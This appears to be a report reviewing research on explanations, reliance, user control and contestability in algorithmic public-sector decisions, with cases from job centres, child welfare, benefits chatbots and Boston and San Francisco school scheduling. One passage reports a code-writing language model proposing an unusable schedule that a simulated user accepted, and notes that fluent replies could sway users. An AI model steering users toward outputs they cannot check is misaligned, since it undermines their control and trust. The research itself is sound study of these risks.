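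None of the explanations made people more accurate. People who read the neutral explanations followed the model more often than people who saw only its prediction, both when it was right and when it was wrong. In the housing example, too, people comply more without getting better at judging when to comply. More persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further. The extremely persuasive ones mainly made people slower, perhaps because their exaggerated language put readers off. Each person judged only 20 cases after a short practice, which may be too few to learn a model's weaknesses. Still, the experiment shows that adding feedback to an explanation does not guarantee better decisions.

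Public officials seldom get feedback nearly as good. A caseworker would have to wait a year to learn whether a housing score was right, and by then she would have handled hundreds of other files. She would never find out for the households that got a home. Child protection workers face the same problem. If a family gets help after a high score and the child comes to no harm, the help may have worked or the score may have been wrong. If the agency closes the report, it may hear nothing more even if the neglect continues.

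People who choose between policies get even less practice. If a school district resets its timetable once every ten years, its planner sees one result in that time and may have left before the next reset. Berger and colleagues warn that late or noisy feedback makes learning harder, so their more hopeful estimate probably does not apply to most policy work.

### Explanations that a person can check

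An official who will not learn the outcome of a decision may still be able to check the explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that explanations helped with one kind of task but not another.

In the first study, 27 people tried to find the missing piece of a pattern in visual puzzles. They answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then saw its explanation, and could change their answer at each step. Accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent after they saw the AI's answer and was 49 percent after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

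Another of the studies used logic questions from the American law school admission test, with AI answers that were right 60 percent of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5 percent of the questions right, while those who also read a language model's explanations got 72.5 percent right, more than the AI itself. The people who read explanations accepted 89 percent of the AI's right answers and corrected 48 percent of its wrong ones, compared with 63 percent and 28 percent for those who saw only the answers.

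A likely reason for the difference is that readers can check a logical argument line by line against the question. This can't be the whole reason, because explanations by human experts raised accuracy only to 55.5 percent. Each version of the test had just 20 participants, and even those given the best explanations missed more than half of the AI's errors.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with advice based on several types of data, found a smaller gain. Plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, without measurably reducing people's ability to override wrong advice. The result was barely statistically significant.

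If explanations improve decisions mainly by letting officials check a tool's output, they should help more with questions about rules than with forecasts. An official can compare an eligibility assistant's reasoning with the housing rules, but she cannot check whether hospital visits make a family more likely to be homeless next year, even if an explanation clearly describes how those visits affected the family's score. And if an explanation does not accurately describe how the model produced its output, checking it will not reveal the model's mistakes.

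### Explanations at job centres

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest field test of explanations, an experiment at an employment service that ran from October 2019 to June 2020. The researchers say only that the service is in the European Union, but its tool matches the Portuguese one described earlier. Counsellors at six job centres saw a rating of each person's risk of long-term unemployment and the estimated probability. The 79 counsellors at three of the centres also saw six factors behind the rating, selected by SHAP, while the 77 at the other three did not. All the counsellors could change the rating, and the researchers later checked who had stayed unemployed for a year or more.

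The explanations made decisions worse, especially when they clashed with what counsellors believed. The model often treated a college education as a sign of higher risk, while counsellors tended to think that a degree helps people find work. Among people the model rated high risk, counsellors with explanations were about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those without them when college education was not among the six factors, and about 14 points less accurate when it was. Most of the extra loss of accuracy came from cases in which they changed the rating.

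Wan and colleagues think the list drew counsellors' attention to the disputed factor and away from the rest of the file. A counsellor who read that a degree had raised someone's risk could conclude that the model made no sense and lower the rating, even though the other five factors may have justified it. Counsellors who saw only the rating did not have this reason to object.

With only three centres in each group, some of the gap could be due to differences between centres. The experiment also doesn't show that officials should keep their own beliefs out of decisions, because, as Wan and colleagues note, counsellors in another setting might know something the model does not, and the same clash could then improve decisions. An agency cannot tell in advance whether the clash will help or harm. These counsellors never learned how accurate they had been, so they had no way to discover that their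 view of degrees was misleading them.

### Scores without explanations

Several other field studies tested predictions without explanations. Their results are relevant to whether a city should buy a model, but they can't show whether explaining its scores would improve decisions.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, in the United States. Supervisors who saw a risk score beside the usual case records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that the score widened racial gaps. Some of the drop in reports may be because more of the highest-risk children were living away from home. Together with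 the earlier trial in which fewer children went to hospital with injuries, this is still good evidence that a risk score without an explanation can help child protection workers.

Child welfare teams in Douglas County, Colorado, mostly ignored a machine-generated risk score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of team meetings that covered 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. For a random selection of the reports, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 after its first discussion. The score estimated the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years. The study found only two cases in which a high score changed a team's decision.

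When the score matched the team's judgment, workers took it as confirmation and moved on. They dismissed scores in the middle of the range as uninformative. When the score differed from their judgment, they looked for faults in the tool, such as too much weight on old records or on a parent's drinking. One team closed a report despite a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them.

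Some of these objections were reasonable, since the workers could read the new report and the model did not use it. But the workers were also guessing. Several expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the model had no data on parents' crimes. A list of the records the model used could have corrected that mistake. Whether it would have led to better decisions is unknown, because the transcripts do not show which children later came to harm. The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the workers knew that researchers were recording them.

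Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. For a random half of the job seekers, the caseworker saw a forecast of how long that person would be out of work. The employment service wanted caseworkers to spot people at risk of long unemployment and help them early. Instead, caseworkers put more effort into people forecast to be out of work only briefly, who then found work even sooner.

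Arni and Körtner argue that the forecast changed whom supervisors could blame. A caseworker looks negligent if someone with a forecast of two months is still unemployed after six, but not if the forecast was a year. Caseworkers who wanted to avoid criticism therefore had a reason to concentrate on the easy cases. This would be a failure even if every caseworker judged the forecasts perfectly, because an official can accept the right predictions, which is all that appropriate reliance requires, and still use them in a way that defeats the policy.

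### Benefits advice from a chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles 45 hard multiple-choice questions about eligibility for food benefits. The caseworkers worked for non-profit organisations that help people apply. One group answered alone, and the others saw chatbot-style suggestions. The researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53 to 100 percent, and most of the caseworkers received some wrong ones.

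Without a chatbot, caseworkers answered 49 percent of the questions correctly. The best chatbots, which were right at least 96 percent of the time, raised their scores by 27 percentage points, and even the worst raised them by 8. But on questions where the researchers could compare right and wrong suggestions, a wrong one cut accuracy from 38 percent to about 20 percent. The damage was greatest on easy questions, which most caseworkers would have answered correctly by themselves. A wrong suggestion reduced accuracy on these by about two-thirds.

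The same caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. On the hardest questions, those with a perfect chatbot got 65 percent right, though they could have got every question right by copying its answers. They reported following the suggestions about 70 percent of the time, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement between good chatbots and bad ones. The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy. So the same people can over-rely and under-rely on a chatbot at the same time, and simply raising or lowering their general trust would make one of these problems worse.

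The experiment did not compare suggestions with and without explanations. The researchers also asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so the caseworkers could not check the suggestions against the rules as they might at work. Gosciak and colleagues propose adding word-for-word quotations from the policy manual and are testing whether these improve accuracy. The idea fits the results for logic questions, but the quotations can help only if caseworkers have time to read them.

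### Deciding first, weighing both sides and practising

Some designers propose that officials record their own decision before they see the tool's, so that the tool cannot shape their first impression. Teams in Douglas County worked in this order and hardly ever changed their decisions after seeing the tool's. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzles, each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, went with 42 percent lower odds of switching to a conflicting answer from the AI. Neither study compared deciding first with seeing the advice from the start, but both suggest that deciding first may replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

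That exchange is not always worth making. Suppose that deciding first leads the housing caseworker to follow 85 percent of the tool's correct proposals and 40 percent of its wrong ones. She now catches 12 of the 20 errors instead of 6, but she also rejects 12 of the 80 correct proposals, so she gets 68 + 12 = 80 files right instead of 82. The city might still prefer that she decide first if the extra errors she catches are serious. A family can lose its home over a missing record, while a needless search for one takes perhaps ten minutes.

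A different proposal is to show the evidence for and against each option, not just the case for the tool's answer. Evidence from the job centres gives this some indirect support. Wan and colleagues found the harm in cases the tool rated as high risk. In those cases it listed only factors that had raised the risk, so a counsellor who doubted the point about college saw no opposing factors to weigh against it. For people at medium risk, the tool listed three factors in each direction, but nobody has tested whether a balanced list would have prevented the mistakes in the high-risk cases.

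*Better Together?*, an interview study by Schmude and colleagues (not the child protection trial of the same name), cites some evidence from research on groups discussing an AI system's recommendation. When people had both the pros and cons of the recommendation, they deliberated more often and more productively. This is encouraging for a school board or a panel of caseworkers, although a better discussion does not always lead to a more accurate decision. A list of pros and cons also takes longer to read, which is a drawback for an official with dozens of files to clear.

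Feedback is the hardest remedy to provide in daily work, but an agency can provide it in training. The city could take 100 old files from households that had received no help, so that their outcomes show what the model was meant to predict. Caseworkers would see each file with its score and explanation, make a decision, and immediately learn what had happened. An afternoon of this might teach them more about the model's weaknesses than years of ordinary work. The city would have to repeat the training whenever it retrained the model, and the results with persuasive explanations suggest that 20 or so cases may not be enough.

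### Whether people can oversee a tool

Many governments rely on officials to catch a tool's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on the subject. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Green objects that such policies assume people can catch these mistakes, while most research suggests they cannot do so reliably.

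His second objection is that oversight makes bad tools easier to adopt. If a council worries that a model is inaccurate, the department can reply that a caseworker reviews every score. The council approves the model, and when it harms someone, the blame falls on the caseworker who failed to stop it. The vendor that built the model and the managers who bought it may escape blame, in which case the rule has protected the institution more than the public.

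Newer evidence supports much of the first objection. Benefits caseworkers often accepted wrong suggestions on questions they could have answered alone, and counsellors at the job centres made results worse when they tried to correct the model. The child welfare teams in Colorado rejected nearly every score that conflicted with their own judgement, which is not a way to find a tool's errors either.

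A score can improve an official's decisions on average even if she fails to notice when it is wrong. The Northampton trial, where supervisors appear to have used a score well, therefore need not contradict Green. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found that people with AI support did better than people without it, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. A department can therefore have good reason to give officials a tool even if it has no reason to expect them to catch the tool's errors.

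Green proposes that an agency first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this case, and the agency could not use the tool until it had democratic approval. He does not want to remove officials or ban the tools altogether, but he thinks an algorithm that violates basic rights or is untrustworthy should not be used at all, whoever checks it.

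The proposal assigns the burden of proof sensibly, but meeting it could require a lot of resources. Northampton's trial took 14 months and thousands of referrals, which a small town could not match. Delay also does harm when a tool would have helped, and the child protection trials suggest that some tools do help.

A cheaper test would meet part of Green's demand. The invented city could mix 20 deliberately wrong scores into 100 old files and count how many its caseworkers catch and how many correct scores they reject. Only half of the caseworkers would see explanations. The city might already require caseworkers to name the two features that lowered a score, but doing so does not show that they can tell a wrong score from a right one. If they caught only two or three of the 20, the city would need to find the errors some other way, for instance by sending households their files before it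 ranks them.

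## User agency and control over what the tool proposes

Officials want to shape a tool's proposals as well as catch mistakes in them. A planner in the invented school district may find no error in a schedule and still want to change it because it starts the youngest children at 7:50. Whether she can depends on her agency, which is her ability to form an aim, act on it through the tool and change the outcome to match.

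Users have less control when they can only accept or reject a tool's proposal than when they can influence what it proposes. For example, if an optimiser proposes a single schedule, a planner who can only accept or reject it decides whether the district changes its hours but cannot ask for a later start.

Agency over a tool is also narrower than autonomy, the capacity to live by one's own values. A parent who moves her child to a private school exercises autonomy but does not change the schedule. A caseworker who can adjust every setting of a housing model may still have to apply priorities she thinks are wrong.

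Feeling in control is different from being in control, and much easier to measure. Adenuga and Dodge (2023), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, point out that researchers have no direct measure of the agency a person had while using an AI system. Researchers who ask users about it learn only how much agency those users think they had.

### Four conditions of control

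Adenuga and Dodge take from earlier research four conditions that affect how much control a person has. The table applies them to the planner.

| Condition | What the planner needs | How the tool could fail her |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant action is available | A box that rules out 7:50 for one school | The screen offers only "accept" and "reject" |
| The action affects the outcome | An optimiser that obeys the box | The box changes the display but not the calculation |
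| She can predict the effect | A rough idea of what a later start will cost | Small requests have large and surprising results |
| She can trace an outcome to its cause | A way to see which request moved which school | A new schedule arrives with no link to what she asked for |

A tool can meet the first two conditions and fail the others. Suppose the planner rules out 7:50 for one school, and the new schedule moves four other schools and costs $300,000 more. She has changed the outcome, but if she cannot tell which of these changes her request caused, she will have to guess what to request next.

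Explanations can help the planner predict and trace results. According to Adenuga and Dodge, a person thinks ahead, acts and then observes the result, and an explanation helps them think ahead better on the next attempt. If the planner learns that a school starts at 7:50 because it shares buses with two neighbouring schools, she can try moving the start time of one of those schools. Some people prefer to begin by tinkering instead, ticking a box and looking at what happens.

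Adenuga and Dodge ask why a system should explain anything if people cannot act on the explanation. One answer is that a household can still plan around a decision or complain to a councillor, but neither gives the household agency through the tool.

Adenuga and Dodge sketch a curve in which agency rises with the first few controls, then levels off or falls because extra ones overwhelm the user. The curve is not based on measurements, but the school district shows why the idea is plausible. If the planner had a box for each of three times at each of ten schools, she could set the 30 boxes in more than a billion ways, although only 59,049 schedules exist. Many of those settings would leave some school with no permitted time. She might do better with limits on bus costs and on the average change in start times, plus the power to fix the time of any one school.

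### Controls that change nothing

A high satisfaction score is poor evidence that users can change anything. Adenuga and Dodge cite research on social media in which people felt more satisfied when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. They use the term "illusory agency" for controls that have no effect, such as some buttons at pedestrian crossings and some "close door" buttons in lifts.

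Adenuga and Dodge would allow illusory controls only in low-stakes settings, such as training exercises, and only alongside real ones. Few public decisions meet these conditions. A parent who wrongly believes that her answers on a website shaped the school timetable has less reason to attend the board meeting where she might have changed it.

A tool's designers can include a useless control by accident. The invented district's optimiser switches from the cheaper schedule A to the less disruptive schedule B only when a minute of disruption is valued at more than $24,000. If the district gives parents a slider that stops at $20,000, they will get A at every setting. Because the totals would change as they moved the slider, they might well conclude that they had chosen A themselves. The district could catch this before launch by running the optimiser with each control at both ends of its range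 and checking whether the proposal changes.

### The appeal of a small adjustment

People value even a little real control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) examines people's reluctance to use a forecasting model once they know it makes mistakes, even when their own mistakes are larger. In the first of three experiments, 288 people predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, and earned more money for better predictions. They knew a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose between using its forecasts unchanged and not using them. Others, if they chose the model, could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles or overrule it for 10 of the 20 students.

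People were considerably more willing to use a model that they could modify, and they made better forecasts as a result. In the second experiment, the size of the permitted change made surprisingly little difference to whether they chose to use the model. In the third, people who could modify the model were more satisfied with the process and had a higher opinion of the model. Tight limits on their changes also led to better forecasts in the long run, after they had received feedback.

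The gain probably came from using the model, since earlier research that Dietvorst and colleagues cite found that people's adjustments often make forecasts worse. A city whose caseworkers ignore an accurate model might therefore benefit from letting them adjust its forecasts slightly. Ratings at the European job centres also became less accurate when counsellors changed them, which is another reason to limit such changes.

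However, if people care so little about how much they can change, a department could satisfy them by giving them very little control. The invented city might let caseworkers move any housing score by five points. The caseworkers might like the model better for it, but the household with 64 points would reach only 69 and still miss the cut-off of 72. The participants also had no responsibility for the students they judged, and a caseworker who has to face the family may care much more about how far she can move its score.

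The experiments also used a task with right answers. A parent who asks for a later start is usually stating a preference, so protecting the accuracy of a forecast does not justify a limit there.

### When one person's control costs another

Adenuga and Dodge imagine a ride-hailing app that lets drivers veto riders, which gives drivers more agency but takes it from riders. Several drivers may turn down the same rider because she lives in a remote area or because of what her name suggests about her background, leaving her waiting. They suspect that one side's gain may always be the other's loss, but they leave the question open. They also doubt that a balance between drivers, riders and the company would be stable. In a classic game theory problem, two competing shops on a street both settle in the middle, but three have no stable arrangement.

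The caseworker's power to move a household up the housing list works much like the driver's veto. The city has only 150 homes, so whenever she lifts one household above the cut-off, another drops below it and may never know. The household she helps gets a home but gains no agency, because the decision depends on whether she believes its story. The city has good reason to keep this power, since it lets her act at once when a hospital visit is missing from the records. But if her screen showed whose place the household would take, she could compare the two files first.

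Users with control over a timetable can sometimes make changes that benefit each other. If two principals each prefer the other's start time and the buses can accommodate the change, both gain by swapping. The housing list allows no such swaps as long as every household wants a home and there are too few homes.

People who have no control individually may gain some by acting together. When the grocery delivery company Shipt replaced a pay formula that its workers understood with an opaque one, workers sent screenshots of their pay to a separate tool, the Shipt Calculator, which pooled the records and showed workers how their pay had changed. Households could pool their housing scores in the same way. Collective action can also leave people who did not take part worse off, as a dispute over school hours in Boston showed.

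### Boston's optimised start times

Boston's school hours mostly dated from 1990, when the district divided its schools among three start times. The schools were supposed to rotate every five years but never did. By 2017 about 74 percent of high school students started before 8:00, which is hard on teenagers because their body clocks shift during puberty. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later than those in poorer ones.

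Buses had made the hours hard to change. Schools with staggered starts share buses, so the cost of a start time at one school depends on the times at others. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe an algorithm that deals with this by minimising

total = Σ *c*(S, *t*) + Σ *c*(S, *t*, S′, *t*′)

The first sum adds up the cost of starting each school S at its time *t*, which might include a penalty for a high school that starts before 8:00. The second covers pairs of schools, and is low when one bus can easily serve S at time *t* and S′ at time *t*′. The algorithm worked in four steps:

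1. It assigned pupils to bus stops and drew up several possible sets of routes for each school.
2. It used these routes to calculate the cost for every pair of schools at every pair of times.
3. It added the district's other aims, each with a weight that reflected its priority.
4. It picked a few schools at random, found the best times for them while the others stayed fixed, and repeated this with new groups until nothing improved.

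The last step can stop at a schedule that is merely good, so it helps to run it several times from different starting points.

The public had its influence earlier, when about 10,000 students, relatives and staff took part in 17 meetings and other consultations, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). The district drew four main aims from what it heard: later starts for high schools, fewer elementary pupils finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many children who have special needs, and savings on buses to spend in classrooms. Keeping families' existing hours was not among them. Families also could not try the model to see what these aims would mean for their own school.

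In December 2017 the school committee unanimously approved a policy based on the aims, and the district published a start time for every school. The plan would cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 percent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 percent. It would also change 84 percent of start times. One school in the Dorchester neighbourhood would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30 (WBUR, *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back*, 2017). Some elementary pupils would start more than two hours earlier.

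More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and protesters carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". On 22 December the superintendent withdrew the new bell times. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he conceded that they had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended.

Families' answers shaped the district's aims. But a parent who favoured later high schools could not have predicted that her six-year-old would start at 7:15, and when the time was announced she could not trace it to any particular aim. By then the most effective thing she could do was help stop the whole plan. The protesters had the final say over the plan but could not use it to get a better schedule.

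### Who lost when the plan fell

The protest also kept other families from getting the hours they wanted. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito (2018) recalls supporting the protesters at first. The researchers later showed him a photograph in which nearly all the protesters were white, although white families made up only about 15 percent of the school population. Ito came to think the plan was better for most people, and that the families who would have gained had probably paid less attention. If he is right, the protesters' veto resembled the drivers' veto but affected a whole city.

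That account omits that two civil rights organisations also opposed the plan, because poorer parents have less freedom to rearrange their work. Figures the superintendent gave parents, reported by WGBH (2017), suggest another reason for doubt. Among elementary pupils, 10 percent of white children started before 8:00, compared with 31 percent of Black and 27 percent of Latino children. Under the plan, just under half of each group would have done so. This was more equal, but more young Black and Latino children would have started before 8:00 than already did.

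Ito thinks people would have accepted the plan if they had understood what the algorithm was optimising. The Boston Globe later published a simulation in which readers could trade off cost, parents' preferences and students' health, and Ito argues that such a tool would have been very useful from the start. The Regulatory Review also favours letting people try a model before it is final, but adds that those who lost out might have objected however well anyone explained the plan.

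The district's own survey gives some support to that doubt. Parents disagreed widely even within a single school, and Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that each extra point of overall satisfaction could require dozens more buses. A tool for trying out schedules could not have removed these conflicts, but it might have revealed much earlier that people cared about keeping their existing hours. The district could then have given stability some weight, though this would have made the schedule less equal.

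### San Francisco's spreadsheet

Two members of the Boston team, Delarue and Martin, got another chance in December 2020, when San Francisco's school district asked for help. A new state law would soon bar high schools from starting before 8:30 and middle schools before 8:00. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (Delarue, Lian and Martin, 2025) describes a method meant to let officials explore schedules for themselves.

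In an earlier summary of the work, Lian calls the difficulty a chicken-and-egg dilemma. Officials know the aims and limits but need researchers to calculate a schedule, and the researchers need officials to tell them the aims. If every new idea has to go back to the researchers, each side keeps waiting for the other. The team built a simple mathematical model of this exchange, and its results suggested that making the two sides less dependent on each other would help more than making either of them faster.

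The team therefore replaced Boston's detailed calculation of bus costs with a simpler estimate. Producing an optimised schedule then took tens of seconds instead of 30 minutes, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches. The researchers generated thousands of varied schedules that would keep bus costs reasonable and made them available through a Google spreadsheet, where an official could tick boxes for the constraints she cared about and get the best schedules that satisfied them.

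This approach gave up some precision in exchange for control. An official could see how each choice affected bus costs, community preferences and existing routines. She could also tick one box at a time to trace a change in the schedule to her own request. The approach also left room for aims that nobody would have put in a formula at the outset. The final schedule, for example, let many neighbouring elementary schools finish at the same time so that their teachers could train together.

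Accounts differ on who used the tools. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* refers to policymakers, while INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, refers to district leaders. Drossman and colleagues, who include Martin, also mention parents and principals. If only officials used the tools, San Francisco's parents may have had no more agency over the schedule than Boston's did.

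In August 2021 all 133 schools moved to one of three start times: 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. The district's announcement (SFUSD, 2021) listed 48 schools that would keep their start time and 15 that would move by an hour or more. The district expected to save about $3 million a year on buses, and the researchers later put the savings at more than $5 million.

In spring 2022, the district surveyed families and staff about the change. The survey was voluntary and covered only elementary and K-8 schools (SFUSD, 2022), so it left out the high schools that the law was mainly meant to help. INFORMS reports that a majority of nearly 28,000 people approved. Shrey Patel's student poster, *Surprise?* (2023), gives 6,304 responses, so the larger figure may be the number of people invited. The poster gives an average satisfaction of 3.26 out of 5, slightly above neutral. Among parents, the average was 4.09 for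 those who got their first choice of time, 2.73 for those who got their second and 1.84 for those who got their third.

Parents seem to have judged the schedule mainly by the time they got, so their answers provide little evidence of whether they valued how the district chose it.

### Why the two cities are hard to compare

The researchers largely credit the spreadsheet with San Francisco's success, but the cities also differed in other ways that would have made change easier there. State law required later starts, so many schools could not keep their old hours. Pupils had also been learning from home during the pandemic, and most schools had already changed their hours more than once, so families whose routines had already been disrupted had less to lose from another change.

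The change was also smaller in San Francisco, where about 62 percent of the schools in the published breakdown got a new start time, compared with 84 percent in Boston. That alone might explain the calmer reaction. But officials may have found a less disruptive schedule because the tools showed them the disruption, in which case the smaller change was one of the tools' benefits. A comparison of two cities is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The researchers had also learned from Boston's failure and might have handled San Francisco better with any software.

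The spreadsheet probably helped officials decide quickly. They had new times by April 2021, about four months after first contacting the team. It is much less certain whether the spreadsheet made the decision more acceptable to parents.

### Asking for a schedule in words

A principal using the language-model tool that Drossman and colleagues tested can make requests that its designers did not anticipate, while a spreadsheet offers only the options built into it. In the test, 436 simulated users had a success rate of 65 percent in conversations, compared with 17 percent in single exchanges.

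The researchers told the simulated users to share everything at once, in case they had held information back in the single exchange because they expected to say more later. The success rate rose only to 26 percent. Some concerns came up only in response to a proposal. A user might ask for a later start, then object to crowded buses only after seeing a schedule that caused crowding.

In the most successful version of the tool, the language model could do only four things: fix or forbid a start time for a school, change the weight of an aim, put a limit on an aim, or remove an earlier constraint. An optimiser then computed the schedule. In one conversation, a simulated principal asked for a 9:30 start at her school and a smaller average change across the district. The tool replied that with a 9:30 start it could not get the average change below 16 minutes, and it offered to relax the limit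 or try 8:40. The principal could then see that her own requests conflicted and decide which to give up.

A version that let the language model write its own code succeeded in 55 percent of conversations. In one conversation, it proposed leaving some schools without a start time, which would make the schedule useless, and the simulated principal agreed because she could not see the problem. A general chatbot with no instructions about the district succeeded in 31 percent. Giving the language model more freedom left users with less control over the result. The gap between the best version and the general chatbot narrowed when the researchers switched to GPT-5, and later models may have narrowed it further.

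Each simulated user had a written score for every schedule, so the researchers could check whether the outcome matched the user's aim instead of relying on how satisfied the user felt. This check is very hard to do with real people, and it comes close to the direct measure of agency that Adenuga and Dodge found missing.

The same scores make the simulated users unlike real ones. The simulated users could check whether a schedule was the best they could get, and every successful conversation ended when they learned that it was. A real principal, who has no such scores to check, may accept a poor schedule because she is tired, or keep asking after she has seen the best one.

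The simulated users' preferences were also fixed, so the tool could not sway them. A fluent reply might lead a real principal to want what the tool can easily produce, and she could then get the schedule she wanted without having controlled the outcome. In the main experiments, the same language model played both the tool and the user, and it may interpret its own phrasing more accurately than that of a parent writing in a hurry or in a second language.

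Each conversation also produced a schedule for only one user. The researchers built 109 sets of preferences around different schedules so that users would want different things, but a district can adopt only one schedule. *Optimization Meets Participation* (Lo) describes a project on San Francisco's school zones that begins to address this problem. Residents react to a proposed map, a language model turns their comments into constraints, and the optimiser draws a new map. The system also records each person's preferences in a form that standard voting methods can combine. The district has used the system in preliminary discussions about boundaries, but this is far from evidence that participating residents got zones closer to the ones they asked for.

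## How people can challenge a tool's output

Most people affected by a public tool never use it, so they cannot steer its proposals as a planner can. A household on the invented city's housing list may first hear of its score when the city turns the household down. The household then needs contestability, the ability to challenge an output or the rule behind it and get the result changed if the challenge is sound.

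A household that knows exactly why it scored 64 but has nobody to appeal to has an explanation without contestability. A household can also win a challenge without an explanation, for example by sending in a discharge letter for a hospital visit missing from its file. A planner using the optimiser can make changes directly, but a household always has to persuade somebody else to make them.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability narrowly, as providing information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. By that definition, a city could make its decisions contestable by sending a letter with this information, even if nobody read the replies. A wider definition from the design researcher Kars Alfrink and colleagues also requires a procedure for getting a human to intervene. The narrow definition is useful for judging explanations,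 but a household that receives such a letter also needs the procedure.

As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out, people cannot contest a rule or an input that nobody recorded. If the city overwrites old entries whenever it updates a file, a household cannot show what information the model had in March.

### Four things to challenge

| Target | A household's objection | Information it needs | Who could change the result |
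|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Our file leaves out a hospital visit | Its own file, with the source and date of each entry | Caseworker |
| Output | Our entries are right, but 64 is wrong for us | How the city calculated the score and how uncertain it is | Reviewer who can override a score |
| Rule | The score ignores our children's illnesses | The features, weights and cut-off, and the reasons for them | Head of housing, council |
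| Decision to use the tool | No model should rank families | The tool's purpose, its test results and the alternatives considered | Council |

A challenge to the data is usually the simplest, because one document can settle it. A household may challenge the output because the city added up the points wrongly, or because a correct total misjudges its situation. A mother who fled a violent partner last week may be in more danger of staying homeless than the four features suggest. Her reviewer must be free to consider facts that the model leaves out. Information about the score's uncertainty would also help her, even though it wouldn't show how the model works. If the city's tests found no reliable difference between a 64 and a 72, she could argue that eight points should not decide who gets a home.

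Explanations of single scores are least useful to people who object to the tool itself. Yurrita (2023) argues in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that explanations should also cover why an organisation developed and deployed the system. A voter who thinks the city should have hired more caseworkers instead needs to know whether anyone considered that option.

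An appeal can fail because it reaches the wrong person. A reviewer with power over only one file cannot add children's health to the model, and a council that changes the model may do nothing for the families the old one ranked too low. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) draws on Australian administrative law, in which an official gives a statement of reasons, the same agency or an outside body can then reconsider the decision, and a court can check whether it was lawful. This sequence could handle most of the four targets, though whether people have a legal right to it varies from place to place. An official who relies on an opaque tool may also struggle to write the statement of reasons.

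### How much an explanation can prove

Even an accurate explanation may be weak evidence that a score is wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) ranks four grounds for a challenge by how strongly they support overturning a decision. The strongest is that the decision is wrong about the person's actual outcome, as when a model predicts that a family will find a home and the family doesn't. The second is that the known facts warrant a different decision. The two weaker grounds concern flaws in how the model treats similar cases, and explanations can establish only these two, even when combined with people's intuitions about what is reasonable.

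Suppose a family with four children learns that the city's opaque model lowers a family's score when a fifth child is born. That looks like a mistake and suggests the model misjudges some large families, but it doesn't show that this family's own score is wrong.

The family would have a stronger case with evidence of predictive multiplicity, which means that models of similar accuracy make different predictions about the same person. If the city trained ten equally accurate models and seven of them put the family above the cut-off, the family's rejection would look like a result of which model the city happened to pick. The city or its auditor would have to run this test, because families can't train the models themselves.

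Another weakness of counterfactual explanations is that they are unlikely to contain enough information to contest a decision in court, according to *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021). For example, an explanation might tell a family that one more hospital visit would have changed the decision, but not whether the city should be counting hospital visits at all.

### Explaining a result and justifying it

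Henin and Le Métayer argue that explanations alone do not make algorithmic decisions legitimate, and that people must also be able to demand a justification. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a system reached its result, from a justification, which gives reasons for thinking the result good. Henin and Le Métayer hold that a justification must refer to a norm outside the system, such as a law or an ethical principle.

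In one of Tajouri and colleagues' examples, a lender refuses an applicant and explains that her debts exceed 45 percent of her income. She replies that she has just found a permanent job. The lender then justifies the refusal by arguing that the limit protects people from taking on too much debt and that every applicant must meet the same standard. This justification lets her dispute whether the limit protects someone in her position, which she could not do from the figure alone.

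Methods that explain a model describe only the model, so they cannot justify its output. For example, SHAP can show that a family's hospital visits added 20 points to its score, but it cannot show that people who go to hospital more deserve a home sooner, so the council has to make that argument itself.

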